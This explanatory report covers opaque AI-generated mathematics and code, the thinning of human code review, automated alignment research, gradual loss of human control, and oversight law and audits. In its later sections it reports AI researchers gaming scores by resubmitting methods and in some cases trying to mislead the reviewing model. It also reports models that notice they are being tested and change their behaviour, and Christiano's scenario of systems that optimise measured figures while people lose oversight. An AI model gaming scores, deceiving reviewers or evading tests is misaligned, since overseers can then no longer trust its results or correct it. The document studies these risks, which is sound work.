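Mathematicians recently had to deal with many such proofs at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of related results.

OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assessed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. They reported that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers had to rely on the written argument for the other results.

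OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most of the results to be right or fixable but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

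Some of the manuscripts were hard to understand even for specialists. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI junk, according to Infobae. Another mathematician noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. These are individual reactions, and nobody seems to have measured what share of the manuscripts experts can follow.

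Later assessments of other AI proofs show that a proof can be checked without being understood. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with both a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, anyone studying the paper is trying to understand an argument that the computer never checked.

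In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. The formal proof has about a million lines. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written version, which has 1,147 pages.

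Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says he released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Reading the proof at one line a second, without a break, would take more than six months. According to the article, mathematicians will probably spend months learning how it works.

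### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could survey. They found a list of arrangements of regions such that every map must contain at least one. The computer then helped show that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map that needs five colours. Since every map contains one, no such map exists.

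*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes how mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem or merely shown that it was true. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the computer program that checked the cases. Even those who could not check every case themselves knew what the cases were for. Some AI-generated proofs may have no strategy that anyone understands.

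Heidari and Mohseni also describe the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a 2026 statement by 16 authors that bases its norms for using AI on the value of understanding. By that standard, a correct proof that only a computer can follow leaves part of the mathematicians' work undone. In August, before its October release, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it expressed respect for the concerns of the declaration's signers and took responsibility for the correctness of ten earlier results, though those concerns extend beyond correctness.

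Engineers usually want results from a heuristic more than understanding. If a company installs a packing rule to use fewer machines and the rule reliably does so, the company has most of what it wanted. A mathematician who learns only that a theorem is true, without understanding why, may have missed the main benefit. Checking could therefore be enough for a scheduler but not for a proof.

### Intellectual debt

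Zittrain compares unexplained answers to a loan. People get the benefit at once and promise themselves to work out the explanation later. Aspirin appeared in 1897, but by Zittrain's account nobody explained how it works until 1995. The information leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, says that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain doesn't object to using unexplained answers in itself, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it.

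Zittrain worries that the debts add up, especially when people combine the answers. If a company has tested ten heuristics separately, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, that it may never have tested together. Zittrain makes this point about drugs, whose interactions often become known only after patients have started taking them. He argues that machine learning spreads the problem to many other fields, where one system's output becomes another's data.

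His example of such an interaction involves two simple pricing rules. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered the same used biology book for more than $1.7 million. One seller always charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

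This example supports Zittrain's warning about combinations, but it isn't really about unexplained answers, because each seller could have understood its own rule perfectly and still been surprised by the result. Understanding the rules did help the biologist Michael Eisen diagnose the problem. He worked out both percentages by watching the prices, and could then see why the price kept rising and how to stop it. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen only that they were absurd.

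The withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of the same danger. An error in one argument invalidated two others that depended on it. A later result can inherit an error even if its own steps are sound. When nobody understands the earlier result, people are less likely to notice that it looks wrong. A complete and correctly stated formal proof would prevent this particular problem.

Zittrain proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where people are using answers they can't explain. Companies would also deposit copies of widely used data and algorithms where academics could study them. He accepts that some answers never need to be explained, such as a machine-learning system's idea for a good pizza topping. He thinks an explanation matters much more when a system predicts patients' health.

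### The case for reliability

Some philosophers think a good record can justify trust without an explanation. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations in 2018. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time.

Medicine seems to support the view that checking a method can replace understanding it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. People also trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis. If it is reasonable to trust a doctor because of her record, it could be reasonable to trust a program for the same reason.

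The comparison with medicine has limits. Human bodies change slowly, so a century of operations is good evidence about the next operation, but if a tool replaces a scheduling rule every few weeks, no single rule will have a long record. The tool as a whole could have one, but a good average across its rules would not guarantee that the newest rule is sound.

A rule's reliability also depends on the conditions it is used in, so anyone relying on c14 has to know whether their items resemble the ones it was trained on. A reliabilist can answer that wider tests would show where a rule works. But testers have to choose which conditions to vary, and without an explanation of why the rule works, as with c12, they may leave out the one that matters.

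Heidari and Mohseni object to the comparison with experts. A patient who relies on a doctor is relying on someone who understands the matter and whom others can question, challenge and hold responsible. When nobody understands an AI's result, there is no such person. They respond similarly to the objection that scientists have always lost some understanding, for instance by letting software do their statistics. In the past, they say, the understanding usually passed to specialists or toolmakers, whereas an AI can both do the work and check it without anyone acquiring that understanding.

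This is a good reply to the argument from ordinary experts, but it doesn't apply to anaesthesia, which no expert could fully explain either. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a treatment can go into use after successful trials while researchers keep looking for the explanation, so they and the reliabilists might approve the same treatments. A reliabilist could regard the matter as settled once the treatment had proved reliable, whereas Heidari and Mohseni think someone still needs to explain how the treatment works.

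### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, people should still try to understand its results, for three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets people foresee and correct failures, and a society that doesn't understand what it is using can't really decide what to do with it. The second reason would be much weaker if people could confirm independently that an AI was reliable and shared their aims. The first is weak for a cache rule, which hardly anyone would want to understand for its own sake.

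For them, a *verified* finding also counts as *understood* only when members of the research community can explain it, defend it and challenge it. The community must keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system. They propose four rules for findings that are verified but not yet understood:

1. Authors who report a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds.
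2. Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands say so.
3. Funders pay for work that explains such findings, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
4. Researchers first try to explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what science is for.

Under these rules, c14's designers would have reported that it beat BestFit on the Weibull problem and that nobody could explain its last line. Anyone who built a scheduler around it would have had to repeat the warning. But explaining c14 would have been a low priority unless companies started using it for something important. OpenAI's planned workshops on its mathematical results fit the third rule, although the company released the results before that work had begun.

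One advantage of the labels is that other people can test them. Reviewers can ask a researcher to explain her result, whereas nobody can see whether she formed her own interpretation before asking an AI. A simple label would still leave out a lot because, as Heidari and Mohseni themselves say, understanding is a matter of degree. A useful label would have to state which parts of a result people can explain.

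They concede that money and time spent explaining a result that already works can't also go towards finding a new one, and that their arguments don't remove this trade-off. If AI could cure a disease sooner, people could die because of a delay. In an emergency, they would therefore let researchers skip the work of understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the decision is democratic and public, and the results get priority for later study. They also want people to review papers, and accept that this will require limits on how many papers each author may submit. Their rules are for universities, journals and funders, and they acknowledge that the rules don't bind companies in the same way.

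### When checking is enough

Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting an opaque method in astronomy. Its training data should cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any biases their own choices introduce. They should test the method first in an area they already know by other means. If they use it beyond that area, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

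These conditions concern whether a method gives accurate answers. A heuristic's answers are also put into action, often without anyone looking at them, so two more conditions are needed. The check has to measure what people want. Otherwise, a bin-packing rule that never overfills a bin will pass even if it wastes most of the bins it uses. Someone also has to be able to notice a failure and switch to another method before the damage becomes serious.

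A project to find asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope meets these conditions well. An asteroid that crosses the telescope's view leaves a trail in the image. Doboszewski and Elder describe how 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network searched the whole archive and found 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701.

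Nobody needs to know how the network recognises a trail, because people can recognise one themselves. The scientists could check directly whether each find was a trail, and a mistake did little harm. The checking was essential because almost a third of the network's finds failed it. The final list is trustworthy because of both the network and the scientists. The scientists learn less from the checks about trails the network missed, but missing a few matters little when the alternative is to leave much of the archive unsearched.

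Doboszewski and Elder contrast this with a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe. It learned from simulated universes to make these estimates to within about 10 per cent, using data on a single galaxy. It passed tests on galaxies from the same set of simulations. But a network trained on the IllustrisTNG simulations failed on the SIMBA simulations, and vice versa.

The training data were therefore too narrow, even though they included about a million galaxies. Such a network is meant to help astronomers learn about the real universe, which may differ from both sets of simulations in ways that matter. Astronomers can estimate the real density by other methods, but with only one real universe to check against, a network could get the number right by luck. They also can't tell which features of a galaxy the network relies on, so they don't know which differences between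 simulated and real galaxies would mislead it. More tests on IllustrisTNG galaxies would make the network look more reliable without showing which differences those are.

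## Can people still oversee systems whose methods AI has developed?

The scientists who searched Hubble's archive could look at every trail their network proposed, because there were only 2,487. Software teams are losing the ability to do the same with code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

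### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code. Colleagues usually review it before someone merges it, and developers can later revert (undo) the changes.

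He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

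The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up much of the difference with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company once had, it later had about 310. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to roughly 65, but the number without any human comment rose from 61 to about 245.

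Merge and revert rates hardly reflected this change. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because developers would have had to undo more AI-written code if it had often broken things at once.

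Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence of understanding. The merge rate can stay steady while review weakens, because changes are easier to merge when reviewers are less strict. To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem and trace it to that change. If a developer had merged c14, the opaque bin-packing rule, into a scheduler whose jobs resembled its training cases, nobody would have had a reason to revert it until the jobs changed.

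A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, so a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody understood the code. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merge. Some reviewers were evidently still paying attention. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

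Open-source projects show a similar decline in scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Developers with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written only by people.

Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organisations and counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other pull requests. The fall in the second group may reflect AI use that left no trace. Reviewers may also write fewer comments per line because each pull request contains more lines.

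### More complicated code

Hao He, who led the company study, had earlier examined how AI tools affect the code itself. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, when the tools were much weaker than today's.

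In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted. Code complexity, which rises with features such as nested branches and loops, increased by 41.6 per cent on average, although one passage in the paper gives 25.1 per cent. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults increased by 30.3 per cent.

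Most of the increase in complexity and warnings happened because the projects grew. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the code and the pace of work, complexity was about 9 per cent higher with Cursor, and the difference in warnings was no longer significant. The 9 per cent figure is the better estimate of how much more complicated AI made code of a given size. But anyone maintaining a whole project has to deal with the full increase, including the part that came from growth.

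Complexity is also only a rough guide to whether people understand a method, as the three lines of c14 show.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies are delegating their own work in the same way. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

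Bodkin and colleagues define Claude as "leading" a task when it completes most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company notes that it used its own models to rate the work. An engineer could understand everything Claude wrote under this arrangement, but the definition doesn't require that, since a person can approve a result just because the score went up.

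Some employees at AI companies say they have lost track of the work AI does for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. In The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, another OpenAI developer, known as roon, predicts that many programmers will soon openly admit they no longer fully understand the code they submit. Roon expects this to cause failures that are harder to debug, but thinks people will still fix them eventually. These are a few people's impressions, and according to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what AI produces for them.

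### Remedies devised by AI researchers

Companies may delegate tasks to AI, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic by having AI systems devise remedies for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

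For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate evaluator then ran three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and calculated how much of the possible improvement each method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

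The baseline is the model's score before training. A result of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a perfect score. The evaluator combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. For example, if a method closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.075 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.425 and the geometric mean is 0.3. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

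Chen and colleagues tested the most successful methods in three further ways. On a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every case. Finally, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained.

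The AI systems also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no clear difference. People contributed mainly by choosing the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

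Chen and colleagues took some care to keep the methods readable. Before training a model, each AI researcher had to write a "mini-paper" describing the method, the data and the reasons for trying it. Another AI compared this with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The mini-paper was fixed before the results came in, so the AI could not adjust its reasons to fit them, but this also means that the mini-paper cannot explain why the method succeeded.

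The main results include no test of whether people who read the mini-papers could explain the methods or predict where they would fail. Specialists would probably recognise most of the methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a published technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer one answer over another, which is also standard. But someone can know exactly how a model was trained without knowing what it learned, and where a method fails depends on what the model learned. The methods also became more complicated as each search went on.

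### Why errors can compound

A faulty method for training AI can do more lasting harm than a faulty packing rule, which wastes bins only until someone replaces it. The training method can affect the next system, which may then help to design or check its own successor. Google DeepMind's learned update rule, which exists only as weights, could pass a hidden flaw to every program trained with it.

Chen and colleagues have already tried a small version of this arrangement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the Petri score was both the target and the final measure, so the evidence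 is less independent than in the main experiments.

The main experiments had a different weakness, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight the researcher had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, if the model missed the same problem as both researcher and reviewer, the count would not include it.

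Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such errors could make automated alignment research fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of the research involves judgments that are hard to check, so people and AI may both accept a convincing argument that contains a serious mistake. Developers would then build the next system in the false belief that they knew how to make it safe. If the research had produced no solution, they would know that they didn't have one.

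Suppose each generation of systems has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error that every check misses. If the generations were independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. In practice they are not independent, because an error in a system that checks other systems could let similar errors through later. The evaluator that never counted tokens, for example, kept rewarding rules that discarded nothing.

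Improvement can compound too, since a more capable system may find mistakes that earlier ones left behind. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether some checks remain independent of the systems they are meant to check. A benchmark written by people, or a measurement of what happens outside the laboratory, can expose an error that two similar models share. Chen and colleagues had such benchmarks because they chose failures that people already knew how to measure, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is harder to supervise.

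### Losing control without a single failure

People could lose the ability to oversee AI-made methods even if no method ever failed badly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and an AI system might lower the number of reports by making it harder for victims to come forward. In his scenario, people at first notice problems like this and change the measure. Later the systems become so complicated that people need AI to find and correct the faults, and that AI also optimizes for what they can measure. The figures continue to improve, while people gradually lose the ability to tell whether things are going well or to change direction.

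*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might let human oversight weaken. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond, even if no AI system is seeking power. Companies also compete, and one that waits for people to understand each decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others. For example, people with less economic power find it harder to defend their interests through politics.

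One objection is that people could use AI to protect themselves. An AI adviser could explain a proposed law to a voter and warn her if it would harm her. This would help a great deal if she could tell whether the adviser was reliable. Another is that people would still own the AI systems and make the laws. This legal control is valuable, but people can use it only if they know which decisions they need to change.

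People have lived for centuries in economies that nobody fully understands, and many have become richer and freer. But Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those economies depended on human work, which gave people bargaining power.

The hardest objection to answer is that the argument is difficult to test. If people can lose control without any visible failure, good results are not evidence against the argument. Researchers would have to look for something else, such as whether an organisation can still reverse a decision to delegate. The software company fits part of the pattern, because its target figure improved while written human review became less common. But there is no sign that its managers had lost the power to reverse this change, and they could presumably have restored human review by accepting slower work.

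### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who can get a loan. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for signs that it is going wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and stop the system.

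The article does not require an overseer to explain how the system works internally. If it applied to c14, the overseer would have to know that the rule can fail badly on small items, but not why. Even this may be a lot to ask, since people discovered that failure only after wider tests. Bodkin and colleagues complain that the article does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. The article probably would not cover an ordinary scheduling rule in a data centre.

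These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Opacity that someone has chosen

Overseers sometimes lack information because an organisation withholds it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that such secrecy often protects the organisation more than the public. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the organisations that design or use decision-making systems as its agents. If the public cannot see how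 a system works, an organisation can more easily get away with using a cheap, careless or biased method.

Organisations often say that applicants would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only when four conditions are met: the system relies on imperfect substitutes for what it is supposed to measure, applicants can change those features, doing so is easy enough to be worthwhile, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving. Applicants can't change their age, for instance, and someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score becomes a better borrower.

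Organisations also claim that their methods are trade secrets. This makes sense if competitors could copy a method before its developer had recovered the cost of inventing it, but it is a weak reason for secrecy when a public agency has already paid to develop the system.

Cofone and Strandburg would begin with error rates, which an organisation can publish without revealing its method. If one group suffered far more errors than another, the law would require the organisation to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the information secret. It could give the most sensitive details only to an auditor. Even if nobody can explain a neural network's internal workings, its developer can say what data it learned from and what goal it was trained to pursue.

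Hidden methods do not always work much better than ones people can examine, which weakens the case for secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites Dressel and Farid's finding that COMPAS, a secret program some US courts use, predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers. In bin packing, Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule slightly outperformed the opaque rules that inspired it. But nobody has found a short, understandable rule that plays Go as well as KataGo, so it would be wrong to assume that a good alternative always exists.

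Google DeepMind published c14 in full and it is still opaque, so secrecy does not explain every opaque method. But developers choose whether to spend time explaining a rule before they use it, and whether to restrict a search to forms that people can understand. An organisation that saves money by skipping this work, while others suffer the consequences of any failure, has the kind of conflict of interest that Cofone and Strandburg describe.

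### Explanations or tested performance

A regulator could forbid organisations from using a method until someone can explain it. It could instead require good evidence that the method works and a named person responsible for it.

US regulation of medical devices mostly follows the second approach. Rost reports that by early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Manufacturers must provide evidence that a device is safe and effective, and report problems after it goes on sale. The agency can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. It can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, which might suit a scheduler whose rules a tool keeps rewriting. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, but most of the devices perform narrow tasks that its reviewers can still assess, and the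 agency had not authorised any generative AI devices.

A responsible person can prevent harm without understanding a system, as long as they can judge its output for themselves. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video can see that there is no weapon. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon outside its operators' communication range, nobody could correct the mistake in time. High-frequency trading is also too fast for a human to intervene. Naming a responsible person in such cases gives the public someone to blame but does little to prevent the harm. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

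A person refused a loan needs an explanation to challenge the decision, and an average error rate doesn't provide one. An engineer who knows why a rule works can also anticipate failures that the tests didn't cover. But requiring explanations would delay some useful methods, and it could encourage organisations to submit accounts that merely sound convincing, like Claude's claim that it adds numbers by carrying the one. A regulator could reduce the second problem by testing whether people can use the explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases.

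Tests and a responsible engineer are probably enough to oversee a cache rule developed by AI, because the engineer can measure its performance continuously and restore the old rule within minutes. The case for demanding reasons that a person can contest is much stronger when the decision is about that person's liberty or income.

The most advanced AI systems are harder to regulate, whether by testing them or by inspecting their methods. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes good test results less convincing. Full access to a model's weights does not solve the problem, because people cannot yet read its methods from them. Rost suggests that disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers. This hypothesis rests on one author's ratings of six cases. Oversight of the most capable models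 is also the most recent, and it is often voluntary, which could explain some of its weakness.

### Testing the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the developers as well as the systems. In a comprehension audit, independent experts would choose a piece of AI research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. Without help from AI, those people would have to explain its design, what the code does and why they made the main choices. For each important part, at least one person would have to give a good answer. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until it fixed the problem.

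The auditors could examine a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 randomly chosen projects all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 per cent. If only 5 per cent would fail, the auditors would need to examine 90 projects to be equally sure of finding a failure.

Bodkin and colleagues would require a team to understand its data, training method and evaluator, where people can still catch an error before it reaches the next system. They would not ask the team to explain why its neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore meet the requirement without being able to say what its model had learned.

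Companies under pressure to release models quickly might try to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. Teams could also cram for the questions, so Bodkin and colleagues would give them little notice. They suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not block a release. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company. Even without penalties, a pilot would show companies how much of their AI-assisted work the people responsible can explain, which none of them now publishes.
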